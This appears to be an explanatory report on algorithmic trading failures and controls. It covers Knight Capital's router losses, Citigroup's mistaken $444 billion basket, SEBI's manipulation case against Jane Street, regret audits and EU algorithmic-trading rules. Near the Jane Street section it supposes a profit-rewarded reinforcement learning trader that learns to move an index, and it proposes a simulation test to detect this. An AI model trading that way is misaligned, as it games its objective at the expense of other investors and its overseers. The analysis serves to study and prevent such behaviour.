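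Stopping the router required much less understanding than repairing it. Someone had to notice that Knight was trading far more than its customers had ordered, and then disconnect the router from the market. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. The router carried at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it would have forced legitimate orders to wait or go elsewhere. That disruption would probably have been minor compared with the money Knight lost in each extra minute of trading.

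### The arithmetic of delay

The loss from a faulty algorithm is roughly:

Loss = r × (detection delay + decision delay + action delay) + U

Here r is the loss per minute while the algorithm runs, and U is the cost of closing the positions it leaves behind. Knight lost $460 million over 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. The $460 million is the final loss on the positions, so the average already includes U, and adding U would count it twice.

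The middle column of the table applies this average to earlier halts. The last column shows the loss if it grows with the square of time, an assumption explained below.

| Time until the halt | Loss at a constant rate | Loss growing with the square of time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $0.9 million | About $1,600 |
| 1 minute | $10 million | $0.2 million |
| 10 minutes | $102 million | $23 million |
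| 45 minutes (actual) | $460 million | $460 million |

Only an automatic control can reliably halt trading within five seconds. A person can realistically halt it within a minute if they are watching the right screen, have the authority to act and can stop the router with a single command. A firm might need about ten minutes if staff have to call a manager and agree on what to do.

The formula also helps to show where Knight lost time. The detection delay was short, at least in the sense that senior staff saw the positions building up at the open and knew something was wrong. Most of the 45 minutes must have gone on deciding what to do and on repairs that failed. An automatic block, or clear authority to disconnect the router, could have saved most of the money, while a faster display alone would have saved little.

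A constant rate leaves out several things, most importantly that heavy buying pushes up the price, so each further batch of shares costs more than the last. If the price moves in proportion to the position, and the position grows steadily, the total loss grows with the square of time. On that assumption, an early halt would have left a much smaller loss than the average rate implies, and the 45th minute alone cost about $20 million. Knight's real losses did not follow such a smooth curve, because the failed repair increased the flow of bad orders partway through. A rush of orders at the open could also have concentrated the losses in the first few minutes.

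A halt also leaves the firm with the positions it has already taken. After one minute at the average pace, Knight would have had nearly $150 million of unwanted positions, and their value would have kept changing until it closed them.

The rate also excludes the damage to the firm's business and to other investors, some of whom traded at worse prices because of Knight's orders. Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). A group that included the rival trading firm Getco bailed Knight out, and the two companies combined the following year.

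### The Market Access Rule

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this kind of failure. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, and firms had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The rule covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a privately run venue that matches orders much as an exchange does), as well as brokers that let customers trade through their connection (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010).

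Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, less than 3% of what it had already lost. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. The table compares the rule's main requirements with the SEC's findings.

| Requirement | Finding at Knight |
|---|---|
| Block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, for each customer and for the firm as a whole | Knight had no firm-wide limit that could automatically block orders |
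| Block erroneous orders, judged by price, size or duplication, one at a time or over a short period | Knight had no adequate check on orders leaving the router |
| Keep a written description of the controls | The description was incomplete, and Knight added one important trading desk only in July 2012 |
| Review the controls at least once a year | The reviews did not consider that the router might malfunction |
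| Have the chief executive certify each year that the controls comply | The certificate said only that Knight had "processes" to comply |

Brokers must also have controls that keep their orders within the other trading rules.

The failure to review the controls properly was perhaps the most serious, because Knight had already received a warning. In October 2011, one of its desks kept using test data by mistake after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

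The rule generally requires the broker to keep direct and exclusive control of its limits. A client that could raise its own limit would be tempted to do so just when the limit was about to stop it from trading. Under a narrow exception in the rule, a broker may contractually assign certain regulatory checks to a client that is itself a broker, but only if the client is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* summarises the 2014 guidance in which the SEC's staff interpreted this exception. Unlike European rules, the rule does not explicitly require a kill switch.

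Examiners still find weaknesses like Knight's. FINRA (2025), in its annual report on the oversight of brokers, criticised firms that run several separate control systems without looking at the total, and firms that leave some types of order out of their price checks. Other firms had let a trading venue set their limits for them, or had no procedure to ensure that temporary limit increases were reversed. FINRA does not say how many firms had each problem, so the report cannot show whether controls have improved since 2012.

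Some of the practices FINRA recommends would have directly addressed Knight's failures. FINRA wants controls to cover all orders in all trading sessions and firms to test whether their hard blocks work. It also suggests comparing the prices of child orders with the market price when the first one was sent, so that the orders' own effect on the price does not change the benchmark.

A pending SEC proposal would leave these core controls unchanged. In June 2026, the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) proposed abolishing Rule 611, which is meant to stop venues from trading shares at a worse price than another venue is displaying. The Market Access Rule exempts brokers from most of its requirements when they route orders for an exchange to comply with Rule 611, although they must still block erroneous orders. The proposal would end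 that exemption for shares and keep a similar one for listed options, so the Market Access Rule could cover slightly more routing than it does now. According to Gayed's *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026), an SEC official expected Rule 611 to end in the first quarter of 2027.

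## Citigroup in 2022: warnings a trader could override

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of European shares typed a number into the wrong box and created an order to sell $444 billion. Automatic controls stopped most of it, but the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. Most of the software worked as designed, whereas Knight's losses ten years earlier had begun with a software defect.

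Two British supervisors investigated the incident. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and large investment firms. This account relies on the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). All times are London time.

### From $58 million to $1.4 billion

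The day was a public holiday in Britain. A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader needed to sell a basket of European shares to hedge part of the bank's side of the deal. The spreadsheet tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly in the order management system, which accepted either a value in dollars or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units, each worth about $7,684, and the system created orders to sell 349 stocks in 13 countries.

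The trader then checked the basket's size in a field that should have shown the number of units multiplied by the previous day's index price. The price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked right to a trader expecting to sell $58 million. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
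|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Received by the execution algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after starting to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade at cancellation | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares in a single stock. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most passed. The London desk had no hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The same block in London would have cancelled the whole basket. A limit of 95% of a stock's average daily volume would also have done so, but the bank applied that limit to orders going straight to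 a venue and not to those going through its execution algorithms.

The 284 remaining orders went to a volume-weighted average price (VWAP) algorithm, which splits orders into smaller ones, sized according to how much of a stock usually trades at each time of day. This limited the damage, because the algorithm had the rest of the day to finish. In nearly 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of what it had received, at about $100 million a minute. Its schedule was also based on past volume, so its own sales did not make it sell faster, as probably happened with the selling algorithm in the Flash Crash.

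At 9:07, the trader opened a risk display to check a colleague's booking. It should have shown a long position of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a short position of $800 million in European shares, growing quickly. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10:30. At the average pace, the bank would have sold about $350 million more in those last three and a half minutes. It lost $48 million in all.

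### A warning in 711 lines

The trader had received a warning at 8:56, before any order left the order management system. A pop-up listed 711 messages, of which 65 concerned hard blocks and the rest soft blocks. It showed only 18 lines at a time, so reading every message would have meant going through 40 screens, or about 12 minutes at one second a line. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override every soft warning with one click, and overrode them without scrolling down.

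The most important message was at the bottom of the list. The basket had exceeded a soft limit of $100 million on its total value, but because market data were missing, the system reported only that it could not find the total. Missing data had already spoiled the trader's own check. A safer design would stop an order whenever a control cannot calculate the value it tests, though on a holiday with patchy data this would also delay some valid orders.

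To intervene, a person has to notice a problem, judge how serious it is and know what to do about it. The pop-up contained evidence of a huge error, but the trader had to piece it together. Hundreds of lines reported much the same problem in different stocks, and the list mixed orders the system had already stopped with orders the trader could still let through. This was made worse because traders were used to seeing the pop-up. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader said it appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

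A single line giving the total would have been much better, but it might not have prevented the error. After the trader overrode the warnings, a second box showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The trader had already checked the value and presumably trusted the result. A hard block on the basket would have stopped it whether or not anyone read the screen.

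### Alerts that nobody passed on

As the orders entered the execution system, it produced 284 alerts in six seconds, one for each order above $25 million. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which Britain kept in its own law after Brexit, requires real-time alerts within five seconds of an event. Citigroup's alerts arrived quickly enough to be useful, but its staff did not act on them.

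The team that normally monitored orders from the bank's own desks was on scheduled leave and had handed over at 8:48 to a desk that usually watched orders from outside clients. According to the PRA, the monitoring system showed that the alerts all came from one trader, but the covering desk did not escalate them. Its staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market, and they called other trading desks and searched newswires to find the cause. They learned of the bank's role from a senior manager after the trader had cancelled the orders.

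A second team watched for signs of disorderly markets. Its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, including those covering most of the value at stake. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later because nobody had replied. A single alert that totalled each trader's orders would have worked better for both this team, which saw too few alerts, and the trader, who had seen too many messages.

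The bank had known about several of these weaknesses. A review of a 2018 incident found that its monitoring system did not rank alerts by size. In 2020, internal auditors reported that nobody checked whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. In May 2021, the bank's router sent more than a million child orders in a single stock, at about 600 a second. A software bug had switched off the check for duplicate orders four months earlier, and the exchange noticed the problem before the bank did. The PRA also criticised the bank for testing controls one system at a time, without following an order through every system.

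The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Together these fines exceeded the trading loss, whereas Knight's fine was a small fraction of its loss. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, fined the bank's German arm a further €12,975,000 (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The German arm had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithms to London but remained responsible for it, according to Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024). ESMA's *Enforcement Snapshot 2024* (2025), which covers national authorities' sanctions under EU financial law, lists a fine of the same amount as its largest.

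### The Nordic flash crash

Cyprus Mail's *Brief crash hits European stocks in holiday-thinned trading* (2022) reported that Stockholm's main share index fell by as much as 8% that morning before recovering most of the loss. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the basket starting to trade. Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges handled €378 million of trades in eight minutes, about five times the average, according to BloombergQuint's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*. Nasdaq Stockholm's circuit breakers applied to individual stocks, each with its own thresholds.

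The sales were by far the most likely cause of the fall, given their timing and the thin holiday market, though the FCA says only that they "coincided" with it.

ESMA and the national authorities first sent questionnaires to a sample of firms. ESMA (2024) announced the wider review in January 2024, and Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reported its completion in July 2025. The guidance came nearly four years after the crash. ESMA (2026) describes the guidance as non-binding, but it interprets the Commission's binding regulation, which already required the controls below.

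### What ESMA expects of a block

The regulation lists five pre-trade controls. ESMA expects firms to apply all of them to every instrument they trade by algorithm, or to justify any omission in their annual self-assessment.

| Control | What it does | Citigroup's London desk in May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders outside set price limits, singly and over a period | No hard block on price before execution; during execution, a stock's orders stopped after a 15% move |
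| Maximum order value | Blocks orders of unusually high value | $2 billion per stock, with no hard limit on the basket |
| Maximum order volume | Blocks orders for an unusually large number of shares | 200 million shares per stock |
| Maximum messages | Prevents too many orders, changes and cancellations | Limits on the rate of orders led to many of the suspensions |
| Repeated execution throttle | Disables a strategy after a set number of repeats until a designated person restarts it | Of little use against a single mistaken instruction |

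Hard blocks are mandatory. Under ESMA's guidance, traders should not override one, even with another person's consent, unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the limit. Where possible, firms should write the limit into the algorithm's code so that nobody can enter a larger order.

Traders must not get around a hard block by splitting an order. A firm with a $4 billion limit would block a $6 billion sale, but two $3 billion sales would pass and put the same pressure on the market. Execution algorithms also split orders, but they do so to trade more gradually, and the parent order should already have passed the check.

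Citigroup's 2018 incident shows how splitting an order can go wrong even when it is allowed. A client wanted the bank to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, without noticing that the matching sale had also been rejected. The purchase pushed up the closing price, and the bank lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. Staff had treated the rejection as a formatting problem when they could have asked what the order was for.

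Soft blocks are optional but strongly recommended. They should alert monitoring staff as well as the trader, especially when several trigger at once. ESMA recommends requiring active input to override one, such as re-entering the order's details. If Citigroup's trader had needed to enter the basket's value in dollars, the trader would probably have typed 58 million, and the system could have caught the mismatch. But if the required detail had been the quantity, the trader might have typed 58 million again and confirmed the error.

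Trading, risk and compliance staff should set the limits together, with support from IT, and document how they did it. Traders know what the business needs, risk staff know how much the firm can afford to lose, and compliance staff know the legal constraints. Firms may let traders set soft blocks but should train them to do so. At Citigroup, traders changed a size limit in one quoting system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval the bank's policy required.

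A size check on child orders alone would have done little to stop Citigroup's basket, because the VWAP algorithm split it into small pieces. ESMA's limits on parent orders and running totals address this, but the basket was a level above the parent orders, since each stock had its own. ESMA's guidance does not set out a limit for baskets, so a firm could follow its wording on parent and child orders and still lack the control that Citigroup needed most. The regulation does require limits on the exposure of a trader, a desk or the whole firm where appropriate, which should cover baskets if firms check those limits before sending orders.

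### Tight limits in fast markets

Tight limits can stop legitimate trades, most often when prices are moving quickly and traders most need to hedge. Citigroup faced this problem in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic. One of its controls suspended an order once the stock's price had moved 5% since the order arrived. The desk that monitored clients' orders raised the limit to 15% because markets were so volatile.

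The change was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it for 26 months. On 2 May 2022, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The PRA concluded that a 5% limit would have significantly reduced the amount sold.

Calibration means fitting the limit to the instrument and the conditions. ESMA wants firms to base it on quantitative data, including price levels, liquidity and volatility, and to retest controls after a major market change. A firm could set the price limit at five times a stock's typical daily move over the previous month. A stock that usually moves 1% a day would have a 5% limit, which would rise to 15% if daily moves grew to 3% and return to 5% once the market calmed. Using earlier days' prices also prevents a faulty order from loosening its own limit.

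Even a well-calibrated limit will sometimes stop a good trade. The European Commission's regulation lets a firm release a particular blocked order in exceptional circumstances, if the risk function verifies it and a designated person authorises it. This takes the decision away from the trader, who is under the most pressure to proceed. ESMA also wants a thorough review, which a firm may struggle to complete while the market is moving. Firms could approve higher limits for volatile markets in advance, with an expiry date.

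Limits meant to catch gross errors can be set high enough to avoid most of this trade-off. The $4 billion basket limit in New York was 69 times the size of the basket the London trader intended to sell, but less than a hundredth of the size of the one the trader created. Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup introduced the same limit in London, cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price limit to 5%. A mistaken basket worth $3 billion could still pass the new basket limit, so the bank also needs soft blocks that traders will read.

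## Jane Street in India: judging a strategy from its orders and trades

On 3 July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's markets supervisor, accused Jane Street, an American firm that trades with its own money, of manipulating Indian share indices. Jane Street made its trades deliberately, unlike Knight and Citigroup, whose costly trades were unintended. The dispute is about why Jane Street made them.

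SEBI set out its allegations in the *Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group* (2025). The figures below come from *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), the copy that the National Stock Exchange of India sent to its members. SEBI issued the provisional order without a hearing, and Jane Street denies manipulation. According to Fortune (2025), the firm had made $4.3 billion in trading gains in India in just over two years, and SEBI said it would seize 48.4 billion rupees ($570 million) of this as unlawful.

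SEBI began to look into the trades in April 2024, after press reports about a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused others of using its secret strategy for Indian options. The exchange already had the trading records, just as CME had Navinder Sarao's orders from the start, but SEBI learned which trades to examine only because of the lawsuit.

### Bank shares and bank options

The case centres on the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares, and options whose payout depends on where the index closes on the day they expire. A call option gains value when the index rises and a put option when it falls, so a trader can profit from a fall by selling calls and buying puts. SEBI measures such a position by its cash-equivalent exposure, which traders call delta. This is the value of the shares that would gain or lose as much as the position does when the index moves slightly.

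On 17 January 2024, the expiry day that SEBI studied most closely, trading in Bank Nifty options was 353 times as large as trading in the underlying shares, measured in cash equivalents. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while only 4,675 traded all three of the largest bank shares. Most option traders treat the index level as given, so anyone who buys enough shares to move the index can influence prices in the much larger options market.

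### 17 January 2024

The Bank Nifty opened 3.2% lower that day, at 46,574, after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. From 9:15 to 11:47 a.m., Jane Street bought bank shares and futures worth a net ₹43.7 billion (₹1 billion was then about $12 million). It was by far the largest net buyer and accounted for 15–25% of trading in most of the shares. Meanwhile it sold calls and bought puts, which added ₹321 billion to its short exposure, 7.3 times the value of the shares and futures it bought. At 11:49 it began to sell the shares and futures. The index closed at 46,064.

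| Position | Morning | Afternoon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank shares | Bought ₹18.5 billion | Sold ₹18.6 billion | Loss of ₹0.62 billion, including futures |
| Futures | Bought ₹25.2 billion | Sold ₹35.1 billion | Included above |
| Bank Nifty options | Short exposure grew from ₹73 billion to ₹394 billion | Exposure peaked at ₹466 billion; Jane Street then closed some options and let others expire | Profit of ₹7.35 billion |
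| Total | | | Profit of ₹6.73 billion |

SEBI alleges that Jane Street held the index up in the morning to sell calls and buy puts at good prices, then pushed it down in the afternoon to increase its profit on those options. With the positions it had built by 11:47, Jane Street would gain about ₹3.9 billion on the options if the index fell 1%, and lose about ₹0.4 billion on the morning's shares and futures. It could therefore afford to trade the shares at a loss.

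SEBI reported the same pattern on 14 other expiry days. On six more days it alleged a different pattern, in which Jane Street traded heavily towards the close to move the final index level. SEBI found most of these days by starting from Jane Street's 30 most profitable days in Bank Nifty options, so the high profits on them prove little. SEBI says that profits are no sign of illegality. A fairer test would also look for these patterns on days when Jane Street lost money.

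### Arbitrage or manipulation

Jane Street told SEBI in an August 2024 letter that it had made such trades to "remove unwanted delta", and it has since described them as conventional index arbitrage. If option prices imply a higher index level than share prices do, an arbitrageur buys the shares, sells the index through options, and waits for the two levels to converge at expiry.

The prices in the order can be used to check whether such a gap existed. Selling a call and buying a put with the same strike price amounts to agreeing to sell the index at the strike price plus the price of the call minus the price of the put. At the end of the first minute of trading, a call with a strike price of 47,300 cost 224 points and the matching put cost 190. The options therefore implied an index level of 47,334, while share prices implied 46,814. By the end of 9:22, the gap had shrunk from 520 points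 to 10.

Part of the gap may not have been real, since prices at a hectic opening can be seconds out of date. But even a gap of 100 points would have been worth trading, and Jane Street's trades were the right ones to exploit it. The prices also fit poorly with the claim that its share purchases misled option traders in those minutes, because the index level implied by the options fell by about 147 points while the index rose by 363.

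Arbitrage does not explain the size of the options position, though. An arbitrageur wants the two sides to be about equal, so that moves in the index cancel out. Jane Street's purchases offset less than a seventh of the short exposure it added that morning, which left it with a large bet on a fall. It may have honestly expected a fall. But if it then found its exposure too large, it could have sold fewer options instead of buying ₹43.7 billion of shares and futures.

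The afternoon trading is even harder to explain, because Jane Street's short exposure kept growing until 1:53 p.m. while it was selling the shares that partly offset it. A firm trying to remove unwanted short exposure would have kept its shares or bought more, unless it had other positions not included in the order's figures.

Other parts of SEBI's case are weaker. SEBI says the trades in shares and futures had no economic rationale on their own, because they lost money. But one side of a hedge or an arbitrage often loses money, so the loss means little until someone looks at both sides together.

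SEBI also compared the price of each Jane Street trade with the price of the trade before it, and added up the differences. For ICICI Bank shares that morning, Jane Street's total was +₹1,653 and everyone else's was −₹1,659, although a share cost only about ₹990. If buyers are offering ₹99 for a share and sellers are asking ₹100, a trader who pays ₹100 after each sale at ₹99 adds ₹1 to their total every time, even if the two quotes never change. The totals therefore show that Jane Street was willing to pay the asking price rather than wait for a lower one, but not how far it moved the price.

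The table lists evidence that would help to separate the two readings.

| Evidence | If it was arbitrage | If it was manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between option and share prices | Jane Street stopped adding to its positions once the gap closed | It carried on without a gap |
| Size of the two sides | Roughly equal | Options much larger |
| Timing of share sales | As the options closed or expired | When a lower index would help the options most |
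| Days with no gap | Few such trades | The same pattern |
| Effect of its own trades on prices, in the firm's research | A cost | A source of profit |

The exchange's records can supply the first four rows. On 17 January, the first row supports the arbitrage explanation for the opening minutes, while the sizes and timing support SEBI's. The records for that day fit SEBI's reading better, but they do not rule out a large, clumsy bet that began as arbitrage.

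On some days, Jane Street traded heavily near the close. On 10 July 2024, it sold about ₹28 billion of bank shares and futures in the last hour, while its short exposure through options reached ₹442 billion. Both were bets on a fall, so this could be arbitrage only if the firm was selling shares and futures it had bought earlier as a hedge. To check that, investigators would need its positions from before that hour. According to a commentary from ECGI, a corporate governance institute, the case blurs the line between aggressive arbitrage and manipulation.

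### The fight over documents

SEBI barred Jane Street from trading until it deposited the ₹48.4 billion. The firm made the deposit, and SEBI lifted the bar on 18 July 2025, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reported that the firm had not resumed trading in India by October 2026.

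In September 2025, Jane Street went to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI's decisions, and complained that SEBI was withholding documents it needed for its defence. A year later, it told the tribunal that surveillance by SEBI and the exchange had found no evidence of manipulation, according to *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026).

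At a hearing in October, Jane Street's lawyer argued that the bank shares had risen while the firm was selling. But heavy selling can slow a rise without reversing it. SEBI argues that Jane Street's buying supported ICICI Bank's shares even though they fell. Both sides need an estimate of how prices would have moved without Jane Street's trades, which an audit trail does not contain.

According to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026), the firm wanted order logs with times, prices, quantities and counterparties. SEBI replied that it had already handed over more than 10 GB of data, and that Jane Street should explain its trades. It had blacked out the counterparties' identities as irrelevant because it did not allege that they had colluded with Jane Street. The identities could still matter, because SEBI says Jane Street lured small investors into bad trades, and the full logs would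 show how much of its options trading was with small investors and how much with professional firms.

On 9 December 2026, the tribunal ordered SEBI to share more documents with Jane Street, as VCCircle's *SAT asks SEBI to share more documents with Jane Street* (2026) reported. Moneycontrol Hindi's *SAT से Jane Street को मिली आंशिक राहत* (2026) called the ruling partial relief for the firm and said the detailed order was still to come. The tribunal has not decided whether Jane Street manipulated the market.

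### What the law asks and the records leave out

A complete audit trail can show what a firm traded, when and at what price, but whether the trading was manipulation often depends on why the firm did it. One of the rules that SEBI cites forbids "knowingly" creating a misleading appearance of trading. Another, which does not mention knowledge, forbids any act that amounts to manipulating a benchmark price. However, India's Supreme Court has described manipulation as "a deliberate attempt to interfere" with the market, which makes purpose relevant there too. American law likewise defines spoofing by the trader's intent to cancel the order.

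SEBI inferred Jane Street's purpose from the size, timing and repetition of its trades, and because it found no other explanation convincing. It applied the "preponderance of probability" standard, meaning that manipulation was more likely than not. That is a reasonable basis for a provisional order, especially when a firm can move its money abroad. A final decision would be much safer with evidence from inside the firm.

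Research notes would show why Jane Street expected the strategy to make money. Any large trader estimates how far its own orders will move prices, and in research on an arbitrage strategy that movement is a cost. The notes would be strong evidence for the firm if its researchers had measured price gaps and subtracted the cost of trading, and for SEBI if they had counted the rise in the index from the firm's own orders as a gain on its options.

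A model's objective, the quantity its designers designed it to maximise, can help in the same way. An objective that rewards a particular closing level would be damning, while one that rewards total profit is compatible with either reading. Messages between traders can show what they expected their orders to do and whether anyone objected. But traders who suspect a supervisor will read their messages may write carefully, so innocent messages are weaker evidence than incriminating ones.

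A warning is also evidence of what a firm knew. In February 2025, on SEBI's instructions, the exchange told Jane Street to avoid large open positions and the trading pattern the exchange had observed. From then on, the firm could not say that it did not know how its trades looked to the exchange. SEBI alleges that on three days in May 2025 the firm traded to move the closing level of another index, the Nifty.

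### When nobody chose the strategy

All this evidence depends on a person having devised the strategy. SEBI wrote that Jane Street "and its trading systems were aware" that share purchases were holding the index at an artificial level. A tribunal can decide what a trader knew, but it is unclear what awareness would mean for a trading system.

Suppose a firm trains a reinforcement learning program to trade bank shares and index options, and rewards it for total profit. In some trials the program happens to buy shares before selling calls. The purchases lift the index, the calls sell for more, and the reward rises, so the training makes that sequence more likely. A day like 17 January would count as a gain of ₹6.7 billion, whether the profit came from a price gap or from a price the program had moved. The firm could end up with the strategy SEBI describes without anyone proposing it in a research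 note or a message, much as FMSB's hypothetical market-making program learned something close to spoofing.

Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and H. Siegfried Stiehl examined this gap in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021). They argue that self-learning "black box" programs can undermine market abuse laws that depend on intent and causation. A prosecutor may have no one to charge if nobody intended the manipulation. It is also hard to link the harm to a particular person's decision when nobody can tell which part of the training produced the behaviour.

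In *AI Trading and the Limits of EU Law Enforcement in Deterring Market Manipulation* (2022), Azzutti proposes three remedies:

- **A definition of manipulation based on harm.** A supervisor would ask what the trading did to the market, whatever anyone had intended.
- **Liability at several levels.** Responsibility could reach both the firm and the individuals involved in the system.
- **Rewards for private "bounty hunters".** Outsiders who detect manipulation would help public authorities to enforce the law.

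A harm-based definition would close the gap left by intent, but liability would then depend on how harm is measured. Any large purchase moves prices, and SEBI's totals for ICICI Bank show how easily a supervisor can produce a figure that wrongly suggests harm. Shared liability seems more useful than a harm-based definition, because a firm chooses the program's objective, the markets it may trade and the limits on its positions, even if the firm does not choose the strategy. Bounty hunters would need order data, and the Indian dispute suggests that supervisors are reluctant to share it even with the accused.

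Firms could also test for the problem before a program goes live by retraining it in a simulated market where its share purchases do not affect the index. If the program still buys shares when they are cheap relative to options, it is probably exploiting a price gap. If it stops buying them, its earlier profit probably came from moving the index. The test is reliable only if the simulation is realistic, but it gives evidence about what the strategy depends on, even if nobody intended to move the index.

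### Measuring regret from outside

An outside audit can also assess how well an algorithm performs. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (Aldridge, 2026) shows how to estimate an algorithm's regret, its shortfall against a benchmark policy, without seeing its code. The auditor needs only the costs the algorithm faced and the decisions it made.

In each period t, the algorithm faces a list of costs cₜ, one for each option open to it, and makes a decision zₜ, such as how many shares to send to each venue. Its total cost is cₜ·zₜ, which means multiplying each quantity by its cost and adding up the results. The benchmark z* is the decision that minimises cost at the average costs c̄. Cumulative regret over T periods is the expected difference between the two:

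Regret = Σ [E(cₜ·zₜ) − c̄·z*]

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together. So:

E(cₜ·zₜ) = c̄·E(zₜ) + Cov(cₜ, zₜ)

If the algorithm's average decision E(zₜ) equals z*, the benchmark's cost cancels out and only the covariances remain:

Regret = Σ Cov(cₜ, zₜ)

An algorithm therefore has high regret if it tends to choose more of something when that thing is expensive. The result also requires each period's costs to be drawn independently from the same distribution.

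Suppose an algorithm buys 100 shares a minute and splits them between venues A and B after receiving each venue's trading cost. Each venue is cheaper half the time.

| | Cost per share at A | Cost per share at B | Shares sent to A | Shares sent to B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is cheaper | 1 cent | 3 cents | 40 | 60 | 220 cents |
| B is cheaper | 3 cents | 1 cent | 60 | 40 | 220 cents |

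Both venues cost 2 cents a share on average, so an even split is a valid benchmark and costs 200 cents a minute. The algorithm also sends 50 shares to each venue on average, as the identity requires. Its regret is 20 cents a minute. At each venue, the cost is 1 cent above its average when the algorithm sends 10 shares more than usual, and 1 cent below when it sends 10 fewer. The covariance is therefore 10 at each venue and 20 in total, which matches the regret. Over 100 minutes, the cumulative regret is $20.

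The conditions matter in practice. If A always cost 1 cent and B always cost 3, an algorithm that split its orders evenly would waste 100 cents a minute, yet the covariance would be zero because nothing varied. Aldridge adds a correction for algorithms whose average decision differs from the benchmark, and says that momentum strategies, which buy what has recently risen, need it. But to calculate it, the auditor has to know the best decision, which is often the hardest thing to find out.

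In the example, as in Aldridge's model, the algorithm also receives each minute's costs before it makes a decision. This suits a program that compares quoted costs across venues. If a program had to act before the cost was available, and costs were independent, its covariance would be zero however good its decisions were. Aldridge also derives versions for costs that depend on earlier costs, and applies the method to US daily share returns from 2016 to 2025.

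With these limits, the audit could help a client check whether a broker's algorithm trades badly, but it cannot test the purpose of the trades. Its basic version assumes that costs are independent from one period to the next, whereas SEBI alleges that Jane Street's morning trades changed the prices at which it traded later. If an auditor applied the method to the trades of 17 January anyway, it would count a profit from moving the index as good performance, just as it would a profit from a genuine price gap.

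## European rules: what a firm must be able to explain, stop and record

An auditor outside a firm can use only the records that exist. European Union law determines many of those records, as well as what a firm must be able to stop and, less clearly, what it must be able to explain. The main law is MiFID II, which has applied to investment firms and trading venues since 2018. Under its Article 17, a supervisor can ask a firm to describe its trading strategies, limits, controls and tests. The detailed duties are in RTS 6, a technical standard that the European Commission adopted in 2016 as Regulation 2017/589. RTS 6 is the source of the requirements for pre-trade controls and five-second alerts in the Citigroup case.

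Neither law deals specifically with AI, so a machine-learning model goes through the same legal steps as any other trading algorithm. Suppose a firm in Amsterdam trains a neural network to predict share prices ten minutes ahead and to decide which shares to buy and sell. A separate execution algorithm splits the orders and sends them to trading venues. Article numbers below refer to RTS 6 unless another law is named.

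### Before the first order

Article 5 requires the firm to decide how it will develop and test the network before using it. The tests must establish that the network does not behave in an unintended manner, that it keeps working in stressed markets, and that staff can switch it off. "Unintended" is fairly easy to define for a rule-based program, because a programmer wrote down what it should do. The network's designers specified only an objective and some training data, so they have to decide in advance what would count as unintended, such as trading on a stale price or building up more of a share than the firm could sell in a day.

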